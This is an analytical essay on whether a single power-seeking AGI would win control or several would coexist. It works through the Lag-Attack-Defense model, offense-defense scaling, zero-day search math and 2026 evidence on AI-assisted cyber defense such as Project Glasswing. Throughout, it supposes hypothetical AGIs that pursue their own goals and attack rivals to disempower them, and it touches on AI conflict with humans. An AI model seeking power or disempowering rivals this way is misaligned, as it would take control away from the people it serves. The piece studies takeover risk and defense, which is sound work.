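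The objection matters less when AGIs face others of similar ability, as most armies in history did. Each could look for countermeasures to the other's weapons equally fast. Resources, alliances and the ability to replace losses would still matter a lot, as they did in 1914 and at the Aztec capital. Both sides would also still face some delays, because even a superintelligence can't make concrete set or patients recover as fast as it can think.

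Misjudgment would probably persist too. More intelligence helps with errors like Foch's, where all the facts are available but the reasoning is bad. It helps less when a rival hides its weapons, or when nobody has ever tested them. Two very capable AIs could still have good reasons to disagree about which of them would win.

An actor's restraint depends on what it wants and what it stands to lose, not on its intelligence. The years after 1945 are a reasonable comparison if cautious governments control the AGIs and could lose everything in a failed attack, but a poor one if an owner or an AI would rather gamble on total victory than share the world.

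## How long a lead an attacker needs

In the example of a 60-day attack and a 25-day defense, both sides started work on the same day. With AGIs, one side will probably start first. If the attacker's AGI arrives 40 days before the defender's, the defense isn't ready until day 65, so the attacker wins even if AI doesn't speed up either side's work.

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein built a model around this head start in a draft called "The Polarity Problem" to study how likely it is that a single AGI will end up in control. They were interested partly because they tentatively think several AGIs would be safer for humans. The paper seems to have remained a draft, since the Center for AI Safety's *Simon Goldstein* page lists it without a journal but gives one for another paper by the same two authors.

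### The Lag-Attack-Defense model

The model has two AGIs that both seek power, and it uses four durations. Takeoff time (TT) is the time from an AGI's creation until it is pursuing its own goals and can plan and carry out an attack or a defense, though it may still be well short of superintelligence. Lag time (LT) is the first AGI's lead, measured from the start of its takeoff to the start of the second's. Attack time (AT) and defense time (DT) are how long an attack and a defense take once takeoff is over. An attack permanently disempowers the rival unless the rival already has a defense in place, in which case the attack fails.

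The leader attacks as soon as it can, which is TT + AT days after its own takeoff began. The follower's defense is ready after LT + TT + DT days. The leader therefore wins if TT + AT is less than LT + TT + DT. Takeoff time appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

DT + LT > AT.

Both AGIs survive only if attack takes longer than defense by more than the leader's lead. The two cases below count days from the end of the leader's takeoff.

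| Attack time | Defense time | Lead | Attack arrives | Defense is ready | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 90 | Day 10 | Day 95 | One winner |
| 120 | 30 | 60 | Day 120 | Day 90 | Several survivors |

In the first case, the follower can defend itself twice as fast as the leader can attack, but it still loses because the attack arrives 80 days before the follower's takeoff ends.

If takeoff lasts 100 days, the attack in the second case arrives 220 days after the leader's takeoff begins, and the defense is ready after 190 days. If takeoff lasts a week, the defense is still ready 30 days before the attack. On this model, whether AI improves suddenly or gradually does not directly affect whether there will be one winner.

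Bostrom imagined a takeoff in which an AI needs nine months to reach the point where it mainly improves itself, and three more to become strongly superintelligent. A project with a six-month lead would then have a superintelligence three months before its rival reached the first point. The model leaves out this gap in capability, because an attack's success in it depends only on whether a defense exists when the attack arrives. Bostrom's version seems more realistic if a much smarter attacker can get through defenses that would stop an equally capable one.

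Time and cost can also favor different sides. A software repair may cost far less than the attack it blocks, which gives defense the advantage by the cost ratio, R, but the repair may still take months to reach every hospital. An attacker who is ready in a week can strike the hospitals that don't have it yet.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest giving AGIs less access to resources, which would slow attack and defense without changing the lead. In their example, attack takes 100 days, defense takes 50, and the leader is 51 days ahead, so the leader can attack one day before the follower's defense is ready. If scarcity makes both attack and defense take 50% longer, the attack is ready on day 150 and the follower's defense on day 126. This works only because defense takes less time than attack.

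Faster AI helps the leader unless it also shortens the lead. Suppose it halves both the attack and defense times in the table's second case. The attack then arrives on day 60, but the defense isn't ready until day 75.

### When nobody knows the times

Nobody can put exact figures on these times, but it is sometimes enough to know which is longest. If either the lead or the defense time is longer than the attack time, the leader wins. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein describe someone who expects the lead to last months and attack and defense to take days, and who therefore gives these cases a combined probability of 92%. That is a minimum for the leader's chance of winning, because the other 8% includes both cases with several survivors and cases where the leader still wins. The leader wins with a lead of 40 days, a defense time of 30 days and an attack time of 60 days, for example, because the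 lead and defense time together exceed the attack time.

A more precise method gives each time a probability distribution. Suppose all three follow independent bell curves:

| | Average (days) | Standard deviation (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Attack time | 60 | 20 |
| Defense time | 30 | 10 |
| Lead | 45 | 20 |

DT + LT − AT averages 30 + 45 − 60 = 15 days, with a standard deviation of √(10² + 20² + 20²) = 30 days. The leader wins if the total is above zero, which is half a standard deviation below the average, so the leader's chance of winning is about 69%. Cutting the average lead from 45 days to 15 would reduce that chance to about 31%.

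These percentages depend heavily on how uncertain the inputs are. In one of the paper's examples, the lead averages 15, the attack time 30 and the defense time 3, and the chance of a single winner is only 0.3%. But the standard deviations in this example are very small, at 3 for the lead and the attack time and 1 for the defense time. Raising the standard deviations of the lead and the attack time to 10 would increase the chance to about 20%.

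Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue provisionally that defense probably takes longer than attack, and that the leader's advantage probably lasts longer than an attack takes. Either condition would be enough to produce a single winner. They base the claim about defense on computer security research, which suggests that attackers have the advantage when both sides invest little, though that may change as investment grows. This research is weak evidence about AGIs that could fight by means other than cyberattacks.

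### Whether the leader would attack

So far the leader has attacked automatically. The next version of the model lets it weigh the odds. Let p be its chance of winning, and let W, F and N be the values it puts on winning, on attacking and failing, and on not attacking. It attacks if

p × W + (1 − p) × F > N,

which means that p has to exceed (N − F) ÷ (W − F).

Suppose victory is worth 100 to the leader and living alongside its rival is worth 60. If a failed attack would leave it with 50, it attacks whenever its chance of winning is above 20%. If failure is worth 0, it needs a chance above 60%, and if failure is worth −100, above 80%. With the 69% chance from the bell curves, it attacks in the first two cases but not the third. If failure would leave it no worse off than not attacking, any chance of success is enough.

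The penalty might be lost trade, sanctions or retaliation. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein would also make victory less attractive, for example by designing AGIs that care little about the distant future and so gain little from ruling it. If winning is worth only 70 and failure 0, the leader needs an 86% chance of success for an attack to be worthwhile. They think it may be easier to influence what AGIs want and believe than to change the three times directly. That assumes developers can give an AGI the values they choose, and an AGI whose developers have done this is probably not the main threat.

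They argue that the follower should almost always defend, because it loses everything if it is attacked without a defense. This holds if defending takes few resources. But suppose the follower estimates a 10% chance of attack and a 31% chance that its defense would be ready in time. Defending would then save it in only about 3% of cases, and a company with other uses for its engineers might decide not to defend, which would raise the leader's chance of winning.

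### Unclear leads and many rivals

Each AGI can also choose whether to attack or defend. A follower that attacks must strike before the leader's defense is ready, so it needs LT + AT < DT. With the average times above, its attack would arrive on day 105, but the leader could have been safe since day 30. The follower would also have no defense if the leader struck first. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that this choice changes little, and that the leader will still usually attack and the follower defend.

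Their reasoning about the leader is less convincing. They treat a failed attack as roughly equivalent to a successful defense, since both leave the leader alive and facing a hostile rival. But a failed attack may be far worse if the rival has nuclear weapons or can get them from an ally. A leader that put all its effort into attacking would also be unprotected if its rival survived.

Doubt about who is ahead matters more. Suppose two AGIs know that attack takes 60 days, that defense takes 30 days, and that one of them is 45 days ahead, but neither knows which one. Each values victory at 100, peace at 60, and destruction or a failed attack at 0. An AGI that knew it was ahead would attack and win.

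If an AGI thinks it is equally likely to be ahead or behind, its best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. If it expects the rival to defend, attacking is worth 50 on average and defending is worth 60, so it defends. If it expects the rival to attack, attacking is still worth 50, but defending is worth only 30 because its defense would be ready in time only if it was ahead. So doubt about who is ahead makes peace possible, but only if each AGI expects the other to defend.

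The paper recommends keeping AGIs uncertain about their position and their rivals' capabilities. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, which is about conflict between AIs and people, recommends measuring AI capabilities better to make war less likely. The two recommendations can be reconciled because rivals benefit from knowing each other's strength when they can make deals, and the Lag-Attack-Defense model assumes that they can't make deals.

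More rivals make total victory harder. If the leader has a 90% chance against each of five rivals and the outcomes are independent, its chance against all five is 0.9⁵, or 59%. It also has to divide its resources among five attacks, and one of the five may secretly be ahead of it. But if all five run the same vulnerable software, the leader could defeat them all by exploiting one flaw, raising its chance back toward 90%. That is why Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein want AGIs to differ from one another.

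In the remaining 41% of cases, the leader still destroys nearly four of its five rivals on average. An outcome with two badly damaged survivors counts as a success for those who hoped for several AGIs.

More projects may also fill the gaps between the leader and those behind it. If an attack takes 60 days and a defense takes 30, a follower that starts 18 days after the leader is ready on day 48 and survives. Followers that start 36, 54, 72 and 90 days after the leader are ready on day 66 or later, which is too late. The leader can no longer rule alone, but only because one rival was close behind. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein still hesitate to recommend more projects, because they would make it harder for people to agree never to build power-seeking AGIs, and harder to find and disable them.

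### How much the assumptions matter

In the model, a single exchange decides the outcome, after which a completed defense permanently stops all attacks from anyone. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein say that they had computer security in mind and that a conflict between AGIs and humans would be more like a conventional war, which the model doesn't describe well.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that friendly superintelligences may be unable to protect people from a hostile one that secretly prepares a lethal virus. They might design a vaccine quickly, but clinical trials and production would still take time. The attacker could release more viruses in the meantime, which would keep extending the time defenders need.

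Repeated rounds can also help a defender who is behind. Italian engineers, for example, redesigned town walls after the first defeats by siege cannon. Whether more rounds help the attacker or the defender depends on how much the first round destroys.

The assumption of equal speed is easier to drop. Suppose takeoff takes 100 days, attack 100 and defense 40, and the leader starts 30 days ahead. Counting from the start of the leader's takeoff, the follower is ready on day 170 and the attack arrives on day 200. If the follower's developers accept a 25% slowdown to make their AGI safer, its takeoff takes 125 days and its defense 50, so it isn't ready until day 205. Takeoff time no longer cancels, and a follower that slows down for safety can lose to a leader that doesn't, even if it would have survived at equal speed. Conversely, a follower that gets through takeoff faster by copying the leader's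 methods would gain time.

One reader of the draft objected that more realistic models would increasingly favor the leader, because it can use its information and resources in many ways that don't fit into a single act called "attack" or "defend." It could buy up chips, for example, or learn about its rival's defenses while they were still under construction. One repair that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention would partly capture this. It makes the outcome a matter of probability and gives the leader a chance of winning equal to

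C₁ᵐ ÷ (C₁ᵐ + C₂ᵐ),

where C₁ and C₂ are the computing power that the leader and the follower spend on the conflict, and m is how strongly an advantage in computing power affects the result. If the leader spends twice as much, it wins 67% of the time when m is 1 and 89% of the time when m is 3. The objection is right if the leader's resources grow faster than its rivals'. But the formula would favor a follower that started late with far more computing power, as a large government might.

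People can also do some of the defending before any AGI exists. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest that developers could find and repair flaws in advance, which they count as a shorter defense time. Advance work may help more than that. In the model, a follower whose lag is longer than the attack time loses no matter how short its defense time is, because it can't start defending until its own takeoff is over. If people have already finished the work, the defense is in place from the start and the length of the lead doesn't matter. This is the strongest argument for programs like Buterin's and Carlsmith's, provided that defenses built by people still work against an AGI.

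### How long leads are now

No existing AI system has shown that it could carry out the kind of attack the model describes, so attack time and defense time, as the model defines them, can't be measured. Researchers have measured leads, mostly by comparing open-weight models with the best closed ones, whose developers keep the parameters private.

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the most capable models, according to the research group Epoch AI. On its index, which combines many capability tests, the gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI measurement found a gap of three months and 7 points, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the gap as slightly wider than in October 2025.

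In hacking, by contrast, the gap between open-weight and closed models has narrowed. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in July 2026, found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The news site The Decoder reported that a later open-weight model, Kimi K3, did better than GLM-5.2 in tests by the institute and its American counterpart, but was still far behind the leading American models at exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser.

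The lead between the same two groups of developers varies by skill. On a test of whether models can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture from photographs, open-weight models were about seven months behind, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page. An attacker needs a lead in the skills the attack requires, and a general index may misstate that lead by months.

These figures also measure only past gaps. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) found that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. By June 2026 the best closed model had reached 60. Lag time here means how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level, which nobody can know until it happens. The next gap could be quite different if progress is speeding up or the leader has begun to keep its methods secret. Developers also use new models internally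 before releasing them, so gaps between release dates can understate a lead.

The gap is much smaller among the leading companies. In Epoch AI's accompanying table, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 158.2, 156.3 and 156.2, with overlapping margins of error. Three different companies released these models within five weeks of one another. If this pattern continued until AGI, several companies might reach it within weeks of one another, while the public might have to wait months.

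With a lead of 30 days, several AGIs survive if attack takes at least 30 days longer than defense. With a lead of 120 days, attack would have to take at least 120 days longer. So a standoff among a few leading companies or governments is easier to imagine than one that includes everyone who can download a model. But a small lead may not stay small, especially if the first company to automate its own research starts to progress faster than the others.

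### When the leader is the defender

A short lead helps only if the leader is the main threat. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) treats the lead as an opportunity to protect people. It points out that the cost of training an AI to a given level keeps falling. Training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

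As the cost of a given capability falls, more people can afford it, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. But developers with the biggest budgets also get more for their money, which they call the performance effect, so these developers usually reach each new capability first. If a new model can find serious software flaws, its developer can use it to repair them before attackers can exploit them with cheaper models.

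This is the Lag-Attack-Defense model with the roles reversed. The leader defends, and the follower's attack succeeds only if the lag time plus the attack time is less than the defense time (LT + AT < DT). Suppose that protecting most of a country's networks takes seven months and preparing an attack takes one. With a lead of eight months, the middle of AISI's range for 2025, the follower can't attack until nine months have passed, when the networks are already protected. With a lead of five and a half months, the middle of the newer range, the follower can attack after six and a half months, before the defenders have finished. AISI warns that defenders now have less time to prepare, according to The Decoder.

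The leader can also lose its lead or fail to use it for defense. Pilz and colleagues note that developers may not notice a dangerous capability until many people have access to the model, which delays defensive work. If the leader publishes its model's parameters, the lead disappears at once, and if someone steals them, at least the thief would largely catch up. The leader also has to want to defend other people, and may need the government's permission to work inside their networks.

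The head start loses much of its value once models reach what Pilz and colleagues call a performance ceiling, where a better model no longer does the job noticeably better. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so nobody gains much from having the best one. If hacking or the design of pathogens has such a ceiling, followers will eventually catch up, and the leader will no longer have a better model to defend with, though the repairs it has already made will still work.

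At the performance ceiling, the leader can still run many more copies of its model than a small group can. The extra copies would help it search millions of lines of code for flaws. They might help little in biology, where Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable model may not find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker one designed. If the follower is a large state, it may run just as many copies as the leader.

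### What to measure

People who expect one winner and people who expect several mostly disagree about whether AT − DT is larger or smaller than the lead. Tests like AISI's compare one model with another, so they give information about the lead. A more informative experiment would give two equally capable AIs the same replica of a hospital network or power grid and have one attack it while the other defended it. Researchers would record how many days the attack took to succeed and how many days it took to get repairs running on nearly every machine, including any time people spent approving them. They would also need the dates on which the first two developers' internal models reached that level of capability.

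In the bell-curve example, learning the attack time alone would greatly change the chance of one winner. If tests put the attack time at about 30 days, give or take 5, that chance would rise from 69% to 98%. If they put it at about 90 days, the chance would fall to 26%. The results would apply only to AIs about as capable as those tested, so researchers would have to repeat the experiment with each new generation.

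## Whether growing investment favors attack or defense

Each new generation of AI lets attackers and defenders do more of everything, such as searching code or flying drones. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that if both sides double their effort, the two increases often don't cancel out.

Suppose a country can afford a wall along only half its border. An invader can go around it. If the country doubles its spending and walls off the whole border, the wall becomes much more than twice as useful. France's Maginot Line didn't extend along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and the Germans exploited the gap in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think France might have done notably better if both sides had spent twice as much.

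Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore let the cost ratio, R, change as spending grows. They write the expected success of an attack as

E[S] = F(A, D),

where A is the attacker's investment, D is the defender's, and S could be the territory the attacker takes or the number of soldiers who get through. In several cases, they find that growth on both sides first helps the attacker and later helps the defender, a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

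This matters for AGIs because software is easy to copy, so attackers and defenders could both enormously increase many kinds of effort. In a shorter essay, *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019), Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that the effects of having more of an existing weapon are easier to predict than those of a new one. They concede that AI's greatest effect might still come from something nobody has foreseen.

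### Soldiers on a border

In their model of an invasion, a border has N places where the attacker might cross. The defender can't tell which the attacker will choose, so it spreads its forces evenly. At most M soldiers can usefully fight for one side at each place, and the attacker needs more than B times the defender's force there to break through. The attacker packs as many places as it can with M soldiers each. The number who get through is

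E[S] = Σ max(0, aᵢ − B × min(M, D/N)),

where the sum runs over all N places and aᵢ, the number of attackers at place i, is max(0, min(M, A − M(i − 1))).

Suppose there are ten places, each with room for 1,000 soldiers per side, and B is 2. If each army has 1,000 soldiers, the defenders spread out evenly, with 100 at each place, and the attackers all go to one place. The attackers lose two soldiers per defender, or 200 in total, and 800 get through. With 2,000 or 3,000 soldiers on each side, 1,200 get through. That falls to 800 with 4,000 soldiers on each side, and to zero with 5,000, because each place then has 500 defenders, enough to stop the 1,000 attackers who fit there.

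Garfinkel and Dafoe call this saturation, meaning that the defender has covered every point well enough to leave no gap to exploit. An invader with 50,000 soldiers would do no better than one with 5,000, so even a country that had outgrown the rest of the world couldn't break through by numbers alone. But the model allows only one round of fighting, while a real invader could send a second wave against defenders the first had worn down. Garfinkel and Dafoe suspect that extra rounds wouldn't usually change the pattern, but they haven't examined this in depth.

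A much more detailed model, which Biddle and colleagues published in 1991, produces the same pattern. The Normandy landings also fit this pattern. Germany had to spread its troops among many possible landing sites, while the Allies were already getting in one another's way on one of their beaches. If both armies had been much larger, Germany could have defended every likely beach more easily.

### Searching for software flaws

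A zero-day is a software flaw that an attacker knows about but the software's developers and users don't. Suppose a program has N flaws, and each unit of effort finds one of them at random. Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula for the attacker's expected number of zero-days is

E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) ÷ N.

If there are 100 flaws and the attacker and defender each find x of them, the chance that the defender has missed any given flaw is (100 − x) ÷ 100. The attacker therefore has x(100 − x) ÷ 100 zero-days on average.

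| Flaws each side finds | Attacker's average number of zero-days | Chance that the attacker has at least one | R, if the attacker needs one zero-day on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 99% | 1.01 |
| 25 | 18.75 | Almost 100% | 0.05 |
| 50 | 25 | Almost 100% | 0.04 |
| 90 | 9 | Almost 100% | 0.11 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 99% | 1.01 |
| 100 | 0 | 0% | No amount is enough |

More searching helps the attacker until each side has found half the flaws, and after that it helps the defender. R also changes greatly, even though the technology stays the same. To have one zero-day on average, an attacker needs to find only two flaws if the defender has found 50, but all 100 if the defender has found 99. People who measured R at different times could easily disagree about whether the technology favored offense.

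The average can be misleading if one zero-day is enough for a break-in. When each side has found 99 of 100 flaws, the defender has missed only one, but there is a 99% chance that the attacker has found it. Equal effort therefore gives the defender almost no protection until it finds the last flaw.

Defenders do better if they search much more than attackers do. An attacker who has found five flaws has a 42% chance of holding a zero-day against a defender who has found 90, but a 5% chance against one who has found 99. This supports the 99-to-1 argument if defenders share what they find.

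Layers of defense also help the defender. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* explains that attackers try to escape the Firefox browser by combining a flaw in the code that displays web pages with one in the sandbox, which isolates each website. Suppose each layer has 100 flaws, of which the defender has found 99. An attacker who has found five in each has a 5% chance of getting through a given layer, but only a 0.25% chance of getting through both.

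Extra layers of defense can also offset a large increase in the number of attacks. If each layer independently stops 90% of attempts, one more layer makes up for ten times as many attacks. Layers help less if one trick gets past several of them. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) also finds that the chance of a breach is more sensitive to the relative speed of attackers and defenders than to the number of attacks.

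### What could stop defenders from catching up

**Stronger attackers may see more flaws.** If the attacker's AI can recognize 150 flaws and the defender's only 100 of them, a defender who finds all 100 still leaves 50. Further searches would find nothing, and the defender might wrongly conclude that it was safe. This danger is greater when a superintelligence faces weaker systems than when the AGIs are about equal. Mozilla believes that "the defects are finite" and that developers can now find them all. It is encouraging that an advanced AI model had found no flaw in Firefox that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. But Firefox's developers designed it so that people could understand it, and a later AI might recognize kinds of flaws that nobody knows about today.

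**The two sides may find the same flaws.** Garfinkel and Dafoe's simple model assumes that each side's discoveries are unrelated to the other's. They note that AI tools might increase the overlap, which would help defenders. There are signs of such overlap. Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, complained about a flood of duplicate reports from people running the same AI tools on the same code (Tom's Hardware, *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports*). A newsletter, *Examine Your Assumptions* (2026), reports that two teams using models from different companies found the same serious flaws in the programming language PHP within days of each other. If both sides find the same flaws in the same order, the outcome depends on who finds them first and how quickly the defender can repair them.

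**Defenders may not repair every flaw they find.** If they repair only a share p, the attacker has x(100 − px) ÷ 100 usable flaws on average. If p is 90%, the attacker still has ten usable flaws after both sides have found everything. If p is 50% or less, more searching by both sides always gives the attacker more usable flaws.

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) compares a defender who can pay only for finding flaws with one who can also pay for faster repairs. In one example, the second defender loses control of its systems to an attacker for less than half as much time, and its total costs are more than a third lower. Faster repairs also give attackers less reason to invest.

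**New code brings new flaws.** Suppose developers add ten flaws a month, and defenders find and repair 90% of all existing flaws each month. About one flaw will remain at the end of each month. If AI helps developers write five times as much code of the same quality, between five and six will remain. Mozilla warns that AI-written code could become too complicated for people to understand, and that its flaws might become harder to find at the same rate as search tools improve. Fewer flaws would remain if developers searched new code before releasing it, as Buterin suggests.

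**Defenses can become targets.** In *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), a mathematical model of AI in computer security, the attacker can both improve its own tools and weaken the defender's. The more tools the defender has deployed, the more the attacker gains by weakening them, so the defender's early advantage can shrink as the defender invests more. An attacker would gain a great deal by corrupting an AGI that guards a whole country's networks.

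### Missiles and other cases

Missile defense may never reach saturation. Garfinkel and Dafoe use a standard formula in which a ship fires D interceptors, divided evenly, at A incoming missiles. Each interceptor has a chance P of destroying its missile, and each missile that survives has a chance Q of hitting the ship. The expected number of hits is

E[S] = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A).

Suppose each interceptor has an 80% chance of stopping a missile, and each missile that gets through has a 50% chance of hitting the ship. Ten missiles against ten interceptors then produce one hit on average, and a hundred against a hundred produce ten. To bring that back to about one, the ship would need nearly 250 interceptors. Equal growth on both sides therefore keeps helping the attacker, although a defender with cheap enough interceptors could still keep up. Defensive saturation would require something like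 a solid wall of interceptors, which would probably get in one another's way.

Garfinkel and Dafoe think drones might be different, because defending drones can hover, coordinate, and take on several attackers in turn. They say it is plausible but far from certain that enough defending drones could close off the air around a target.

The balance also depends on what defenders choose to cover. They can't prepare a vaccine for every possible pathogen, but a city has a limited number of rooms that need air filters. A search for hidden weapons factories might reach saturation on Earth, but not in the solar system. Persuasion may have no saturation point, since someone who resists one argument can hear a different one the next day.

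*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) measured how attack and defense scale with computing power when an attacker searches for text that makes a language model fail. When defenders doubled the computing power used to train a model to resist attacks, attackers had to use more too, but less than twice as much. Larger models did better, and if that trend continued, attack would eventually take more computing power than defense. But no model trained this way could reliably resist an unfamiliar attack that put the text at the beginning of the prompt. The models were small by today's standards, so the results are weak evidence about AGI, but they show that a defender can use a lot of computing power to train against known attacks and still be vulnerable to others.

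### The dangerous middle

Even if defenders eventually win, the period before saturation could be worse than the present. Suppose each side can now find ten of a program's 100 flaws, and AI doubles that number every six months. The attacker's average number of zero-days rises from 9 now to 16 after six months and 24 after a year. It then falls to 16 after 18 months and to zero by the end of the second year. An attacker who expected this would have a reason to attack early, before its zero-days became worthless.

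Defenders would avoid most of this danger if they had the head start that Pilz and colleagues describe. If defenders find 90 flaws while the attacker can still find only ten, the attacker has one zero-day on average.

### How to tell when defenders have caught up

The number of flaws found doesn't by itself show how many are left, because it rises when people search harder. Mozilla made between 20 and 30 security fixes to Firefox in most months of 2025 and 423 in April 2026, according to a chart reproduced by Simon Willison. The jump could mean that Mozilla is clearing out most of the old flaws or that there are a great many more to find. A lasting fall in the number of flaws found, while people searched at least as hard, would be better evidence that few are left to find.

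The overlap between independent searches is more informative. Suppose one team finds 40 flaws in a program and another finds 50. If 20 flaws are on both lists, the second team found half of the first team's flaws, so it probably found about half of all the flaws, and the total is about 100. If only two are on both lists, the total is probably about 1,000. Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools* describes an older economic model in which the overlap between attackers' and defenders' discoveries was 9% in young software and only 0.8% in mature software, levels that would be very far from saturation.

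The duplicate reports about Linux suggest that findings overlap more now, but people who use the same tool will find the same flaws even if the tool misses most flaws, so the two teams should use different AIs and methods. Another test would be to have a much stronger AI search a program that one AI has already searched thoroughly, with the code unchanged apart from repairs. If the stronger AI found almost nothing, Mozilla's claim that developers can find every flaw would be much more convincing.

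*Perché nel 2026 stanno esplodendo le vulnerabilità* (IlSoftware.it, 2026) reports that Gartner analyst Craig Lawson expects the average severity of new flaws to fall in 2027 as AI helps developers clean up old code. There is little sign of a turning point yet. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) cites Google's finding that attackers' use of software flaws has grown by almost 100%. Security expert Bruce Schneier predicted in 2018 that AI would eventually make it feasible to find and repair every flaw in a program. In November 2026, Schneier's *AI Vulnerability Finding* repeated an unverified social media estimate that 3% of all critical software flaws ever recorded were found in the previous month.

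## What AI has done to attack and defense in computer networks

The number of known software flaws doesn't show whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, because it rises in either case. Economists, government testers and security agencies published better evidence in 2026, and computer networks now have more of it than any other field in which AGIs might fight. Some of this evidence comes from real companies, but none of it comes from a case where equally capable AIs attacked and defended the same network.

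### What attacks cost before AI

Stuxnet, a malicious program that came to light in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017), Rebecca Slayton concluded that it very likely cost the attackers much more than the defenders, which would put the cost ratio, R, above one. This contradicts the common assumption that attacking computers is cheap and defending them is expensive. Making distant machinery fail in one exact way takes far more work than breaking into an office computer. Slayton thinks attackers usually succeed because defenders manage their systems badly and because most attackers have simpler goals than Stuxnet's.

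High costs didn't prevent this attack. Slayton estimates that each side valued the stakes at roughly a hundred times its spending, so neither probably worried much about cost. An attacker who expects to gain 100 by spending 1 would still come out far ahead if the price rose to 10. The owner of an AGI might value defeating a rival even more highly, so a costly attack could still look worthwhile.

Stuxnet is only one case, and it was unusually ambitious. Lohn notes that cost estimates for offensive operations vary by six orders of magnitude. If a defense costs $1 million and an attack costs between $1,000 and $1 billion, R could be anywhere from one thousandth to one thousand.

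To examine what AI might change, Lohn collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in computer networks, nine that defenders do, and 48 claims about cyber conflict from a paper by Jervis and two colleagues. Defenders design their own networks and can monitor them, and intruders need time to get through. Attackers choose the target and the moment, have less bureaucracy, and don't need their tools to work every time. AI could strengthen either side's advantages. Software that monitors a network constantly makes slow intruders easier to catch, but AI intruders may move faster. Lohn expects 44 effects in all, which don't show which side AI will favor overall, and he calls his assessments preliminary.

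He also considers who will have the AI, from a few approved users to anyone. In April 2026, an American AI company began what amounted to a large trial of restricting AI to a few approved users.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview can find software flaws and write working programs to exploit them with little human help. On April 7, Anthropic announced that its Project Glasswing would let a small group of organizations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and Cisco, use the model to defend their own software and open-source software.

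*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares 13 Glasswing firms, which have access to Mythos, with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's rules exclude from all its models. Mosk counts the flaws each firm disclosed each month from October 2025 to September 2026. If disclosures would otherwise have grown at the same rate in both groups, any extra growth among the Glasswing firms is the effect of having Mythos.

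Before they had access to the model, the Glasswing firms disclosed an average of 29 flaws a month each. Their disclosures then rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms, or about 36 more a month for each firm. Disclosures of the most damaging kinds of flaw increased about two and a half times. The model also seems to have found more than the easy cases, because disclosures of flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as a missing check on who may open a file, rose about as much as those of flaws that a crash reveals. Mosk found no effect when he repeated the analysis as if the program had started a year earlier, so an older trend is unlikely to explain the result.

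The estimated effect depends heavily on which firms are used for comparison. Adding nine Russian firms changes almost nothing, but this is weak confirmation because they disclosed only ten flaws between them. Relative to 26 large firms outside China that weren't in the program at first, the Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by only about 40%, and that estimate is less certain. Those 26 firms could use the same public American AI models as the Glasswing firms, so the smaller figure may be closer to what Mythos itself added. But this comparison has to stop in May, before the largest increases, because Anthropic gave about 150 more organizations access in June.

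The firms' own security teams found about four flaws a month per firm before they had Mythos and 32 afterwards. That increase accounts for only about a third of the total rise. Reports from outsiders roughly tripled, although independent researchers didn't have Mythos. Outsiders may have used the best public AI models on famous American products more often than on Chinese routers, which would make the effect of Mythos look larger than it was. Public credits don't show how large the effect was. In an early count, the security company VulnCheck found only one published flaw whose record explicitly credited Glasswing.

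Other companies may have benefited too. After the launch, outside researchers who had specialized in the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it than researchers who had never worked on it, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other firms outside China. Mosk thinks competition from Mythos pushed the specialists toward software it hadn't searched, although some of the decline may have begun earlier. Most of the increase in outside reports to the Glasswing firms came from newcomers.

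### What happened to attacks

Finding flaws helps defenders only if attackers would otherwise have used them. Before the launch, attackers exploited about 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. That share then fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms. Mosk considers the decline suggestive but not established, partly because there are only 13 Glasswing firms and attacks on Chinese products usually become known much later.

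The number of flaws that attackers exploited didn't change noticeably. If firms disclose 1,000 flaws and attackers exploit 14, the share exploited is 1.4%. If firms then disclose 2,200 and attackers still exploit 14, the share falls to 0.6%, but nobody has suffered fewer attacks. Something similar seems to have happened here, since the extra flaws were mostly ones that attackers weren't using.

That is still useful, because attackers might have found those flaws later. If defenders are finding flaws before attackers do, the number of zero-days that attackers use should eventually fall. It hadn't fallen by the end of Mosk's data, but attackers had probably prepared most of that period's zero-day attacks before April. The Glasswing firms also have only about four such cases a month, so Mosk's six months of data can't rule out a moderate rise or fall in attacks on them, though they do rule out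 a doubling.

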